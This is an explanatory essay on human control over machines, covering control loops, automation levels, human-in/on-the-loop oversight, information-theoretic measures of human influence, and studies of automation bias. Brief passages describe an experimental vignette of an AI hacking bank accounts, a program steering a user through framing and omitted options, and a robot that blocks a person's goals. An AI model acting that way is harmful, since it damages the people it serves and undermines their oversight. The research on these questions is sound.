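# How connectivity, sensors and mobility change human control over machine outcomes

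## The parts of a machine that affect an outcome

Human control over machines is people's ability to determine what machines cause to happen. It depends partly on how well a machine works and partly on which jobs people keep for themselves. A computer that only prints answers changes nothing until someone acts on an answer. With a network connection, the same computer can send commands to other equipment. Sensors, which turn features of the world into data, let it respond to events that nobody has typed in. Wheels, legs or rotors let it move and act in other places. Each addition alters what people can see, decide and stop, so each bears on the argument about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe.

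Engineers describe what such machines do as a control loop, a repeating cycle of sensing a situation, deciding what to do and acting on it. An actuator, such as a motor, valve or brake, turns the decision into a physical effect. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) treats deciding as a mapping from inputs to actions, which doesn't require thought. In this sense, the bent metal strip in an old thermostat decides. The cycle has to repeat because the surroundings keep changing and because each round of sensing also picks up the effects of the last action. A person or a machine can carry out any of the three steps.

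### One heating system, built four ways

For example, the owner of an office building wants to keep it within two degrees of 20 °C. A caretaker manages the heating with the help of a computer program. The table gives four versions of this arrangement, each keeping the parts of the one before.

| Version | Who senses | Who decides | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone | The caretaker reads a thermometer | The program recommends, the caretaker accepts or refuses | The caretaker turns the valve |
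| Networked | The caretaker types in the reading | The program | A motor on the valve, at the program's command |
| Sensor-equipped | The program's own thermometers | The program | The motor on the valve |
| Mobile | Thermometers in the rooms and on the unit | The program, which now also chooses the place | The unit's heater and wheels |

A standalone machine is a fixed computer with a keyboard and screen but no network connection, sensors or actuators. The caretaker types in 17 °C, and the machine recommends opening the boiler valve to 60 percent. Nothing happens until the caretaker walks down to the boiler and turns the valve, so they can notice a silly recommendation and choose not to follow it.

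The networked version sends the setting straight to the valve, so a typing error can now do more harm. If the caretaker enters 27 instead of 17, the boiler shuts down, and nobody is beside it to wonder why. The network also increases the caretaker's influence in another way, because one person can now run the boilers of ten buildings.

Once the program has thermometers, it can correct the valve every minute, all night, without waiting for the caretaker. But it treats their readings as the temperature of the whole building, so one thermometer in a patch of sunlight can leave the far side cold.

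The mobile version of a heater is a wheeled unit that stores heat and drives to the room that needs it. An architect chooses a radiator's location once, but a program repeatedly selects where the mobile heater goes, including when two rooms are cold at once. The heater also has to get past people standing in the corridor.

Google's data centres went through part of this sequence with cooling instead of heating. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a 2016 system that recommended settings, which human operators vetted and carried out. The operators found that this took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could have the savings without the manual work. Largely for that reason, they handed over the acting step. In the 2018 version, a cloud program takes a snapshot from thousands of sensors every five minutes,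 predicts how possible actions would affect energy use, and sends its chosen settings back over the network. Cooling efficiency was 12 percent better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30 percent better nine months later.

The stages in the table sort machines by the parts they have, but real machines acquired those parts in a different order. By 1950, according to *Robotics* (Moravec, 2003), the psychologist W. Grey Walter had built electronic "tortoises" that steered around obstacles to reach a lighted recharging hutch. They had sensors and mobility but ran on vacuum tubes, with no computer and no network. In 1954 a driverless electric cart began pulling loads around a grocery warehouse in South Carolina; carts of this type followed signal-emitting wires in the floor. General Motors installed the first Unimate later, in 1961. This hydraulic arm stood in one place and repeated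 stored sequences of motions. It fits none of the four versions because it had a powerful actuator and very little else.

### What it takes to be in control

The caretaker with the sensor-equipped system performs none of the three steps and still gets a building at 20 °C, so who performs the steps does not settle who is in control. Chin and colleagues define control with such cases in mind, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, ones "that are not a foregone conclusion", and reliably achieve them. On this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen anyway, and an honest lottery winner did not control the draw, because they could not reliably win. The party that sets a goal may be a person, a company or a whole community, and it can be separate from the system that achieves the goal, as with an ordinary thermostat, which achieves goals but does not set them.

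The definition leaves "plausibly" and "reliably" to context, so two people can look at the same heating system and disagree about whether its owner controls it. It also makes control relative to a person and a goal. A tenant who wants 23 °C has no control over a thermostat that the owner has locked at 20 °C. One party can also lose control without another gaining it. If the boiler fails in a snowstorm, the caretaker loses control of the temperature, but the program does not gain it. Chin and colleagues emphasize this last point because much writing on AI assumes that people lose control only when a machine takes it.

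They give four requirements. Somebody must be able to set goals and reset them when they fail or stop making sense. All three steps of the control loop must work. The system must have requisite variety, meaning enough possible responses to match the disturbances it meets. If a system contains smaller systems, their goals must be sufficiently aligned with the larger goal and with each other. For example, two mobile heaters that each serve one floor and draw on the same store of hot water can both work well and still leave the building cold.

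Requisite variety comes from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, whose own summary, in the collection of his aphorisms kept by the Cybernetics Society, is that "only variety can destroy variety". The reasoning is short. If a heater responds in the same way to two different kinds of weather, the building ends up at two different temperatures. To cancel every disturbance, the heater therefore needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general form:

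V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here V(E) is the variety left in the outcome, V(D) the variety of the disturbances, V(R) the variety of the responses, and K the variety that passive buffering absorbs. The subtraction works if variety is counted in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. If eight kinds of weather each call for a different amount of heat (3 bits) and the heater has four settings (2 bits), at least 1 bit remains, and the building will vary between at least two temperatures whatever the program does. Insulation that halves the number of weather conditions that matter absorbs the remaining bit and makes a single steady temperature possible. The formula gives only a minimum, since a badly written program can leave much more variety in the outcome.

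Strength and timing are both dimensions of variety. Chin and colleagues give the examples of a heater too weak for a blizzard and a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year, neither of which can keep people comfortable. They also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in operation, given the limits that people put on its choices. For example, Gamble and Gao report that Google's engineers restricted the cooling program to a narrower range of operation than it might have used, accepting smaller energy savings in return for safety and reliability.

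Each part added to a machine, such as a sensor or a means of moving, gives it more ways to respond to a disturbance, which helps the people whose goal it serves. The same responses can also work against them if the machine's goal is slightly wrong, and rules meant to prevent this remove some of those responses. More capable parts can therefore strengthen or weaken human control, depending on the goal and the rules. Information theory can measure each party's influence on the outcome, but not whether anyone wanted that outcome.

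### Degrees of automation

Engineers long described automation with a single scale. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's 1978 version had ten levels, from a person who does everything to a computer that decides and acts without regard to the person. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed that designers choose a level of automation separately for each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

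The four functions are the steps of the control loop, with the middle step split into analysis and choice. A smoke alarm acquires and analyses information automatically and leaves the choice and the action to whoever hears it. Google's 2016 system automated the analysis and most of the choice, and left the action to people. Two machines can sit at the same point on a single scale and yet leave people with quite different work. Separating analysis from choice also shows how people can lose influence while appearing to keep it. If the program does all the analysis and shows the caretaker one recommended setting and a green button, the caretaker still formally makes the choice, but has very little to base it on.

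In a 2020 paper available from STS Roundtable, Ben Shneiderman raised a different objection to the single scale. It can represent only situations in which more automation means less human control. The caretaker's thermostat is a counterexample because it is more automatic than a hand-turned valve but gives the caretaker more control over the temperature. A machine's level of automation alone is therefore poor evidence of how much influence people have lost, though this does not show that automation is harmless.

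### In the loop and on the loop

On the old scale, the step from level five to level six matters more than most. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves, which is called having a human in the loop. At level six, it acts unless the person objects within a limited time, which is called having a human on the loop.

These terms have long been used in the debate over autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defines a weapon as having a human in the loop if it needs a human command before it selects targets and uses force, a human on the loop if its operator can override it, and a human out of the loop if it acts without any human input. The report adds that supervision of a human-on-the-loop weapon can be so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop.

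Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the spatial picture with a causal test of whether a process would still produce a decision without the person. If it would not, the person is a "gate". If the process carries on by default but the person could have prevented or changed the result, the person is a "switch". The test applies to one process at a time, so the result can vary within a single vehicle. Their example is a car that waits for the driver's confirmation before it changes lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The driver may still have some influence over the braking by adjusting its sensitivity beforehand. Baum and Laux count such rules set in advance as a form of control on the loop, provided that people can revise them in light of how the machine behaves. Otherwise, the rules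 are just part of the design.

Requiring a person to approve each machine decision is often no safer than giving a person the power to intervene, because the approver may simply approve everything. Baum and Laux argue that somebody outside the process with the training, information and authority to intervene may protect people better than a rubber-stamper inside it. Approvals can also be too frequent for a person to keep up with. At one decision every five minutes, a Google operator who had to approve each change would face 288 approvals a day. Under the 2018 arrangement, operators can instead leave AI control at any time. They also defined safety limits in advance, and a local control system at the data centre checks every command against its own constraints before carrying it out.

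Connectivity, sensors and mobility widen what a machine can do, but the people who set it up decide how much of that it does without asking. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay on AI programs that carry out tasks with software tools, treats autonomy as something developers choose. With the same underlying program, the user may be an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer. An agent that can use only a calculator may run for weeks unattended, while one with access to the whole web may stop and ask before every step. Likewise, the heater on wheels could wait for permission before each trip, and the networked valve could run for years without anyone looking at it.

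### Who else has influence

Those people are often not the operator. A truck driver, as Chin and colleagues observe, neither designed nor built the truck's brakes, and can only check them, use them and report a fault. In the heating system, the caretaker shares influence with at least five other parties:

- The designer fixes the heater's maximum power, how often the program takes a reading, and what it does when a reading is missing. European AI law calls the company responsible for this work the provider.
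- The owner chooses the target temperature, pays for the fuel and decides whether there is a caretaker at all. An organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority is, in the same law, a deployer.
- The maintainer calibrates the thermometers. One that reads two degrees high will keep the building two degrees too cold, with every other part in perfect order.
- A bystander opens a window, or stands in the corridor where the mobile unit needs to go.
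- An intruder needs to get into the building to tamper with the standalone version. The networked version is open to an intruder on another continent, and a sensor-equipped one to anybody who can hold a lamp to a thermometer.

This matters when something goes wrong, because the operator is usually the easiest person to blame. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) classifies how human-in-the-loop arrangements fail and concludes that the failures are often outside that human's control. It calls for the law to assign responsibility accordingly and to stop using the person at the controls as a scapegoat. A caretaker who approves a bad setting because of a badly calibrated thermometer makes the final decision, but that decision may have affected the outcome less than any other.

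## Measuring the human and the machine share of an outcome

To compare a caretaker's influence with that of a heating program, researchers use information theory, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 to study communication. Its basic quantity is entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain something is before anyone observes it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time has 0.47 bits, since anyone who bets on heads will usually win, and a coin with two heads has none. If the possible values of Z have probabilities p, the formula is

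H(Z) = −Σ p log₂ p

Knowing one thing often makes another less uncertain. The conditional entropy H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty left about Z for somebody who knows Y. The reduction in uncertainty, H(Z) − H(Z|Y), is the mutual information between Y and Z. It is the same in both directions, so umbrella sales provide as many bits of information about rain as rain provides about umbrella sales. Mutual information alone therefore cannot show which of two things caused the other.

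Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, built a measure of human influence from these quantities:

human share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is the action that the person and the machine finally take, and Y is the set of all the machine's variables (its readings, its analysis and the action it selects). The human share is 0 if Y fully determines Z, and 1 if knowing Y doesn't help predict Z. Douer and Meyer assume that no noise arises inside the combined system, so any uncertainty about Z that remains once Y is known must come from the person. They call this share causal responsibility, as distinct from role responsibility, which is the duties that come with a job.

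Suppose the heating program recommends opening the boiler valve on half of all mornings and keeping it shut on the rest, and the caretaker follows 90 percent of each kind of recommendation. The valve then opens on half of all mornings (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once the recommendation is known, the caretaker's action is as uncertain as the 90 percent coin, at 0.47 bits, so the human share is 0.47. The caretaker rejects only one recommendation in ten but accounts for almost half of the variation, because it is hard to predict which recommendations they will reject.

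| What the caretaker does | Human share |
|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 0 |
| Follows 99 percent | 0.08 |
| Follows 90 percent | 0.47 |
| Follows 75 percent | 0.81 |
| Ignores the program and tosses a coin | 1 |
| Does the opposite every time | 0 |

The caretaker's share also depends on how often the program recommends opening the valve. If it does so on only one morning in ten, H(Z) falls to 0.68 bits, and the caretaker, who still follows nine recommendations in ten, has a share of 0.69.

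### How the share falls as machines improve

Douer and Meyer calculate how often a sensible person should follow a machine, using a weapon system that labels whatever it detects as a target or as "noise", something that resembles a target. An operator then decides whether to attack. The machine and the operator observe different properties of the object, such as its heat and its shape, and neither property is conclusive. The model describes how well each can distinguish targets from noise by its sensitivity, which is the distance in standard deviations between the average reading for a target and the average for noise. A sensitivity of 0 means no ability to distinguish them.

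A rational operator who knows how good the machine is will need less evidence of their own to decide that a target is present when the machine reports one, and more when it reports noise. As the machine improves, these two thresholds move apart, until hardly anything the operator observes would change the decision. In Douer and Meyer's calculations, the human share of the outcome drops below 20 percent once the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, and is very close to 0 above three times. If the machine has less than a third of the operator's sensitivity, the operator accounts for almost all of the outcome. When the two sensitivities are equal, the human share is 40 to 60 percent if both are high and 60 to 80 percent if both are low, because a poor machine adds little even to a poor operator's judgement.

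These figures assume that the designers and the operator want the same things. If the designers worry mostly about missed targets and the operator mostly about dead civilians, the machine will report targets on evidence that the operator considers too weak. With a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, a large difference in priorities raises the human share from under 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent. The share rises because the operator now has a reason to disregard good information, even though the operator knows no more than before.

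The model gives the same human share whether the human is in the loop or on the loop, because the operator has the final word either way. Douer and Meyer conclude that the distinction can matter less than people think, and that demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". The shares are equal only because the model leaves out time. Suppose an operator on the loop disagrees with one machine decision in ten but reacts in time to only a tenth of those. The machine's choice then stands 99 percent of the time, and the human share in the earlier example falls from 0.47 to 0.08. An equally slow operator in the loop would delay every decision, but the machine would not act without them.

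*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the model with behaviour in two laboratory experiments, where participants classified items with help from automated aids of varying quality. The predicted shares correlated strongly with the measured shares and with participants' own ratings of their contribution. However, participants who were bad at the task and had a good aid relied on it too little, so their share was larger than predicted and their decisions were worse than they needed to be. Other people make the opposite mistake, automation bias, and follow a machine against good evidence, so the size of a person's share does not show whether they decided well.

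### What the share leaves out

The formula measures how unpredictable people are to somebody who knows the machine's variables, and good judgement is only one source of unpredictability. A caretaker who tosses a coin every morning, without looking at the recommendation or the thermometer, has a human share of 1, which is higher than that of any caretaker who ever takes useful advice. A caretaker who does the opposite of every recommendation out of spite has a share of 0, even though this makes the building much less comfortable.

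A different error occurs when the person and the machine agree. Suppose the caretaker and the program each have an accurate thermometer, and the caretaker would make the same decisions without the program. Their choices always match because the cold weather causes both. The program's choice therefore predicts the action perfectly, and the measured human share is 0. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain that measuring causal influence in such cases requires an intervention, because observed frequencies are not enough. For example, an investigator could replace some recommendations with random ones and see whether the caretaker still followed them.

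A finer division of information helps to explain these errors. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, split what a person and a machine jointly reveal about an outcome into four parts:

- unique human information, available only from the person
- unique machine information, available only from the machine
- redundant information, available from either
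- synergistic information, available only from the two together

If the person and the machine together determine the outcome, Douer and Meyer's formula counts the unique human information and the synergistic information in the human share. It assigns all the redundant information to the machine, so the caretaker who agrees with the program scores 0.

Synergy also makes the shares harder to interpret. For example, a staircase light may have a switch at each end, with a person flipping one at random and a machine flipping the other. Knowing the position of only one switch doesn't help in guessing whether the light is on, so the human share is 1, and the same calculation gives the machine a share of 1. If the two parties always agree, both shares are 0. Because the shares can add up to 2 or to 0, a human share of 0.47 does not mean that the machine's share is 0.53.

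Synergy also occurs when people work with AI systems. Riedl and Rosas reanalyse an experiment in which people answered questions alone and then with an AI system. The participants improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone. With its help, they went from a wrong answer to a right one on 17 to 19 percent of the easiest questions and on 31 to 38 percent of the hardest. However, the four-part division gives only three equations for four unknowns, so researchers must choose a definition of redundancy, and some of the requirements behind the competing definitions contradict each other. The full calculation is also intractable for six or more sources, and the heating system has seven, counting the designer, owner, maintainer, bystander and intruder.

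*From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a discussion of AI-assisted research in information theory, calls a percentage split between human and AI extremely difficult to quantify and unnecessary. A person's reformulation of a problem may make an AI-generated lemma possible, which in turn makes the rest of the person's proof possible. The paper recommends describing who did what instead. That is good advice for a single proof, but less useful to an engineer comparing two alarm designs.

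The human share leaves out the influence of designers. In the weapon example, they choose how much evidence the machine needs before it reports a target, but that choice is part of Y, so it counts toward the machine's share. The human share also leaves out anything that never varies, because a constant has no entropy. The owner who fixed the target temperature at 20 °C may have affected the building more than anyone else, but contributes 0 bits until they change it.

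The formula also gives every action the same importance. If the operator in the earlier example overrides one decision in a thousand, their share is about 0.01, even if that override prevents a fire. A low share is therefore weak evidence that an operator is useless, particularly when the operator is there to prevent rare disasters.

Finally, the model assumes that the statistical pattern does not change and that a long enough record reveals it. But the pattern can change as operators learn or get tired and as machines receive software updates. Douer and Meyer suggest repeating the calculation at different times to see whether the result stabilizes. Because the measure needs stable conditions and a long record, it is most suitable for machines in routine use, such as control room alarms, and least suitable for a new machine's first serious accident.

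### Judging a single event

Questions about responsibility usually concern a single event. In 2011, the Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion through a trader's unauthorised deals, and its chief executive resigned. An inquiry found that the bank had not acted on a warning from its own risk systems. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) uses the case to ask whether people who ignore a correct warning always deserve blame. The original formula requires frequencies from repeated use of a machine, which a single event cannot provide, so the paper adds two other measures.

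The measurement compares three estimates of the situation: one based only on the machine's information, one based only on the person's, and one that combines both in the best way.

share in the information = D(both, machine) / [D(both, machine) + D(both, person)]

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and 1 for distributions with no possibilities in common. The closer the combined estimate is to the person's own, the larger the person's share.

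In their example, one item in five is a real signal, and the machine is a somewhat better detector than the person. The machine reports a signal, which on its own makes the probability of a signal 72 percent. The person's observation strongly indicates noise, and on its own makes the probability 1 percent. Together they give 8 percent. The distance from this combined estimate is 0.58 for the machine's estimate and 0.16 for the person's, so the person provided 79 percent of the information, despite being the weaker detector in general.

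The other measure asks how reasonable the person's choice was. It takes the expected payoff U of the choice and compares it with that of the best available choice:

reasonableness = e^(U chosen − U best)

In the example, rejecting the item has an expected payoff of 7.6 and accepting it has one of −8.4. The person rejects it, a decision that scores 1, while accepting would have scored almost 0. The item then turns out to be a real signal. On these numbers, the person made the right decision and was unlucky, as anyone in the same position would be 8 percent of the time.

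Douer and Meyer's additions address some of the objections to the original formula. Someone who decides by tossing a coin no longer looks like an ideal operator, because many of their choices will score near 0 for reasonableness. But the formula still leaves out the designers, and the reasonableness score depends on the units of the payoffs. In another of Douer and Meyer's examples, two choices are almost equally good and the slightly worse one scores 78 percent. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten, as a switch from tens of dollars to dollars would, lowers that score to 9 percent. An investigator would need to choose the units before looking at the case.

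### Influence that nobody has used

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of potential influence in 2005, called empowerment. It is the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions A and what it later senses, S:

empowerment = max I(A; S)

The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If every action has one definite result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can bring about and tell apart.

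This makes empowerment easy to calculate for simple movement. On a large open floor marked out in squares, the mobile heater can move one square north, east, south or west at each step, or stay where it is. In one step it can reach 5 squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. In three steps it can choose among 125 sequences of moves, but many of them end on the same square, so it can reach only 25 squares, or 4.6 bits. In a corner, walls block two directions and it can reach only 10 squares in three steps, or 3.3 bits. A heater bolted to the floor has 0 bits by this measure. So does one that moves but cannot sense where it is, because empowerment requires sensing as well as acting.

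Salge and colleagues stress that empowerment concerns what an agent could do, regardless of what it does. They compare it to a corkscrew, which people prefer to own even when they have no bottle to open. A heater that stays parked all winter still has 4.6 bits of empowerment, even though it has warmed only one spot. An emergency stop button adds to an operator's empowerment even if nobody presses it for a year, but Douer and Meyer's formula would then give the operator a share of 0. The two measures differ most for a human on the loop, whose influence consists mostly of actions they could take but rarely need to.

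Machines that move can also change people's empowerment. A person in a narrow corridor who can reach 7 squares in three steps has 2.8 bits of empowerment. If the heater parks right beside them, they can reach only 4 squares, which lowers their empowerment to 2 bits. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the single-agent formula does not extend directly to several interacting agents. The person's options in the corridor depend on what the heater does next, so their empowerment is undefined until somebody specifies how the heater behaves.

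More options do not always help people get what they want. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a person with four possible goals, three moves and a robot assistant. The robot can unlock a board of seven switches and block every route to the goals. The person can then flip one switch or none on each move, which gives eight options (3 bits) per move and 9 bits of empowerment over three moves. If the robot instead freezes the switches and opens the routes, the person can reach any of the four goals but has only 3.7 bits of empowerment. A robot instructed to maximise the person's empowerment would therefore unlock the switches and leave the person unable to reach any goal.

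Mutual information between goals and results can also mislead. In a second example, a person has two possible goals and a device that delivers the chosen one 90 percent of the time. If the device is rewired to swap the two results, an observer can infer the person's goal just as well as before, but the person now rarely gets what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that none of their information measures is "the amount of control the human exerted". They have more trust in the probability that a person would attain each of a range of goals if they tried. This measure comes closest to Chin and colleagues' definition of control as reliably achieving the goals one sets, but somebody must first list the goals, and their choice of goals affects the answer.

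### How people divide causation and responsibility

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments on how people in Britain and the United States judge an incident in which an AI system makes money by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated how much each party caused the harm, on separate scales from 0 to 100. In the second experiment, three groups read versions that differed in who chose the goal (making money) and the means (hacking).

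| Who chose what | Rating of the user | Rating of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the means | 82 | 62 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI chose the means | 51 | 80 |
| The AI chose both | 48 | 78 |

The ratings changed sharply when the AI chose the means, and hardly any further when it also chose the goal. Douer and Meyer's formula would give the user a share of 0 in every version, because it counts the AI's selected action among the machine's variables, and that action settles the outcome even if the AI only copied the user's order. The participants' answers make more sense here. The formula suits machines that advise people but needs changing for machines that carry out people's instructions.

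In other respects the ratings are less consistent than the formula. A human who told an AI just to make money scored 51, but when Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, an AI that gave a human the same instruction scored 27. When they described the AI as two components, a language model that planned and a tool that acted, the user's rating fell from 51 to 25, although the user had done nothing different. Under the formula, splitting Y into two parts would leave the human share unchanged. Adding a company that had released the AI without safety tests also lowered the user's rating but barely affected the AI's. Participants rated the company, which the formula omits, as a major cause.

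*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found that working with an AI can make people seem more responsible for a bad outcome. Its four studies, with about 1,800 participants in total, described a pair of bank workers whose loan decisions went wrong, without indicating which was at fault. Participants assigned the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human, even when they imagined being that person. The effect appeared in all four studies, though they were not preregistered.

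These results are compatible with the hacking experiments, in which the AI often got most of the blame, because the studies make different comparisons. Nyilasy and colleagues compare humans in two kinds of team, while Carro and Lagnado compare a human with an AI in a story that makes clear who did what. Both papers explain their results by perceived autonomy: people hold a party responsible to the extent that it seems free to have acted otherwise. When the facts are unclear, people assume that the human had this freedom. An operator with a human share near 0 may therefore still get much of the blame after an accident.

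### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and officials debating autonomous weapons have asked for "meaningful human control", a phrase since applied to cars, surgical robots and hiring software. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) acknowledges critics who call the idea ill-defined and inattentive to the circumstances in which machines operate. It starts from two conditions proposed by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. Under the tracking condition, the system of people and machines must respond to the relevant human moral reasons, much as a thermometer responds to temperature but not humidity. Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must properly understand both its capabilities and its moral significance.

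Douer and Meyer propose the human share as a measure of meaningful control because they assume that such control requires some causal responsibility. The coin-tosser shows that a high share is not enough, since a coin does not respond to anyone's reasons. A high share may not be necessary either. A thermostat's owner has a share of 0 in each valve movement, yet the system does what the owner wants for reasons that the owner and the designer understand. The result depends partly on where the share is measured, since the owner's share in the choice of temperature could be large if somebody collected data on how that choice varied. For a weapon, it matters a great deal whether a person needs to influence each attack or only the rules for attacking, and the formula does not determine which is needed.

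Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derive four properties to make the two conditions usable by engineers. People should specify the morally significant situations in which the system may operate. The people and the machine should represent the situation in compatible ways. A person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. The machine's actions should be explicitly linked to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

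Numbers are most useful for checking whether responsibility matches ability. One of the paper's test cases is a car that can complete whole trips by itself, a feature its manufacturer advertises. The driver may take their hands off the wheel but must watch the road constantly and take over when an alarm sounds. This gives the driver full authority and, formally, full responsibility. An experimenter can test whether the driver also has the ability by triggering the alarm at random moments in a simulator and counting how often the driver changes what happens next.

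## Standalone machines that act only through people

A standalone machine affects outcomes only through a person, such as the caretaker in the heating example. The person describes the situation to the machine, interprets its answer and acts on it.

The program has only the caretaker's description to work from, so it cannot take an open window into account if the caretaker does not mention it. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) points to a similar problem in medicine. A patient who already has a theory about their illness may emphasise the symptoms that fit it, and so steer the model toward that theory.

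Once the answer arrives, the caretaker can check it against a second thermometer or their memory of last winter. They can also ask again with more detail, which helps if the first description was incomplete. If the program contains a faulty assumption, though, it will probably affect the new answer too. The caretaker can also refuse to turn the valve, but they must then decide for themselves how to heat the building.

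The program can still steer a caretaker who does all of this. It can present the same setting as protection for the pipes or as an extra £30 on the bill. If it lists five settings, a caretaker in a hurry will probably try the top one. It can also leave out the cheapest remedy, shutting the window. Omissions are the hardest to correct, because the caretaker can check a claim about the pipes but has no reason to look for an option the program never lists.

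### When the machine removes options

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a machine narrows people's choices. Their 274 participants watched ten videos from a simulated delivery drone, each ending in a critical situation such as bad weather or a failed propeller. After each video, they had up to seven seconds to choose an action, such as flying higher or landing immediately. The screen always showed six actions, but for some groups a simulated AI greyed out all but four, two or one of them. Participants could also reject all the available actions.

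The group with one selectable action chose correctly more often, and faster, than any other group. The design guaranteed most of this, because the one action they could select was always the right one. More surprisingly, reducing the options from six to two did not measurably improve accuracy. *Give Me a Choice* (2024), an earlier report on the same experiment, contains a likely reason. When the experimenters removed options, they kept the wrong actions that people had chosen most often in a previous study, so few people would have picked the removed options anyway.

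On the tenth flight, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated their responsibility for it. Those with one selectable action felt less responsible than the rest, but it made no difference whether the others had two, four or six. A second option was apparently enough to make people feel responsible, even when the machine had selected both. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering pseudo-choices. Participants with only one option rarely rejected it, so their human share, as the previous section defined it, was close to 0. The participants were not trained drone operators and no real drone was at risk, so professionals might feel differently.

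### Following wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, reports that automation bias, or following a machine despite good evidence that it is wrong, was first described in aviation and later in medicine. It also describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

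Language models can explain their answers, which gives a doctor more to check but can also make a mistake more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this from the summer of 2025. The 44 participants, all doctors in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

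About 70 percent of the doctors chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The group with error-free advice scored 85 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with planted errors scored 73 percent, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. These averages include the three cases in which both groups got error-free advice, so the difference on the other three was probably larger. But the trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether partly wrong advice was worse than none.

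In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 questions about skin disease without help, then saw a language model's answers and the sources it cited. They judged whether the sources supported each answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

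The model's sources affected which of its errors physicians accepted. In 48 cases, a physician began with the right answer and the model gave a wrong one. Physicians who saw no support for the model's answer in its sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a source supported the model kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The groups are small, and the questions with misleading sources may have been harder. Chanda and colleagues do not call this automation bias, because the physicians resisted wrong advice about two-thirds of the time overall. The result is still troubling, because a careful doctor should read the sources.

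Doctors may rely on AI less in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients, in which researchers looked for signs that specialists were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could not reliably tell apart the notes of doctors with and without the chatbot's help. This suggests the doctors did not copy wholesale, but it does not show how they would have treated a serious error by the chatbot.

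### Loss of skill

People need skill to notice a wrong answer, and they may lose that skill, or never acquire it, if a machine does the work. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the better controlled of their two experiments with fraction problems, 585 participants first solved three easy problems alone. They then worked on eleven more, about half of them with an AI assistant that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three final problems. Participants who had used the assistant solved 71 percent of these, compared with 77 percent for those who had worked alone.

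The loss was concentrated among people who asked the assistant for answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who asked only for hints or clarification solved 76 percent. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between them could explain part of this gap, although their scores on the first three problems were similar. The session lasted about 15 minutes, so the result shows that people learn less when they skip the practice, but not that they lose long-held skills.

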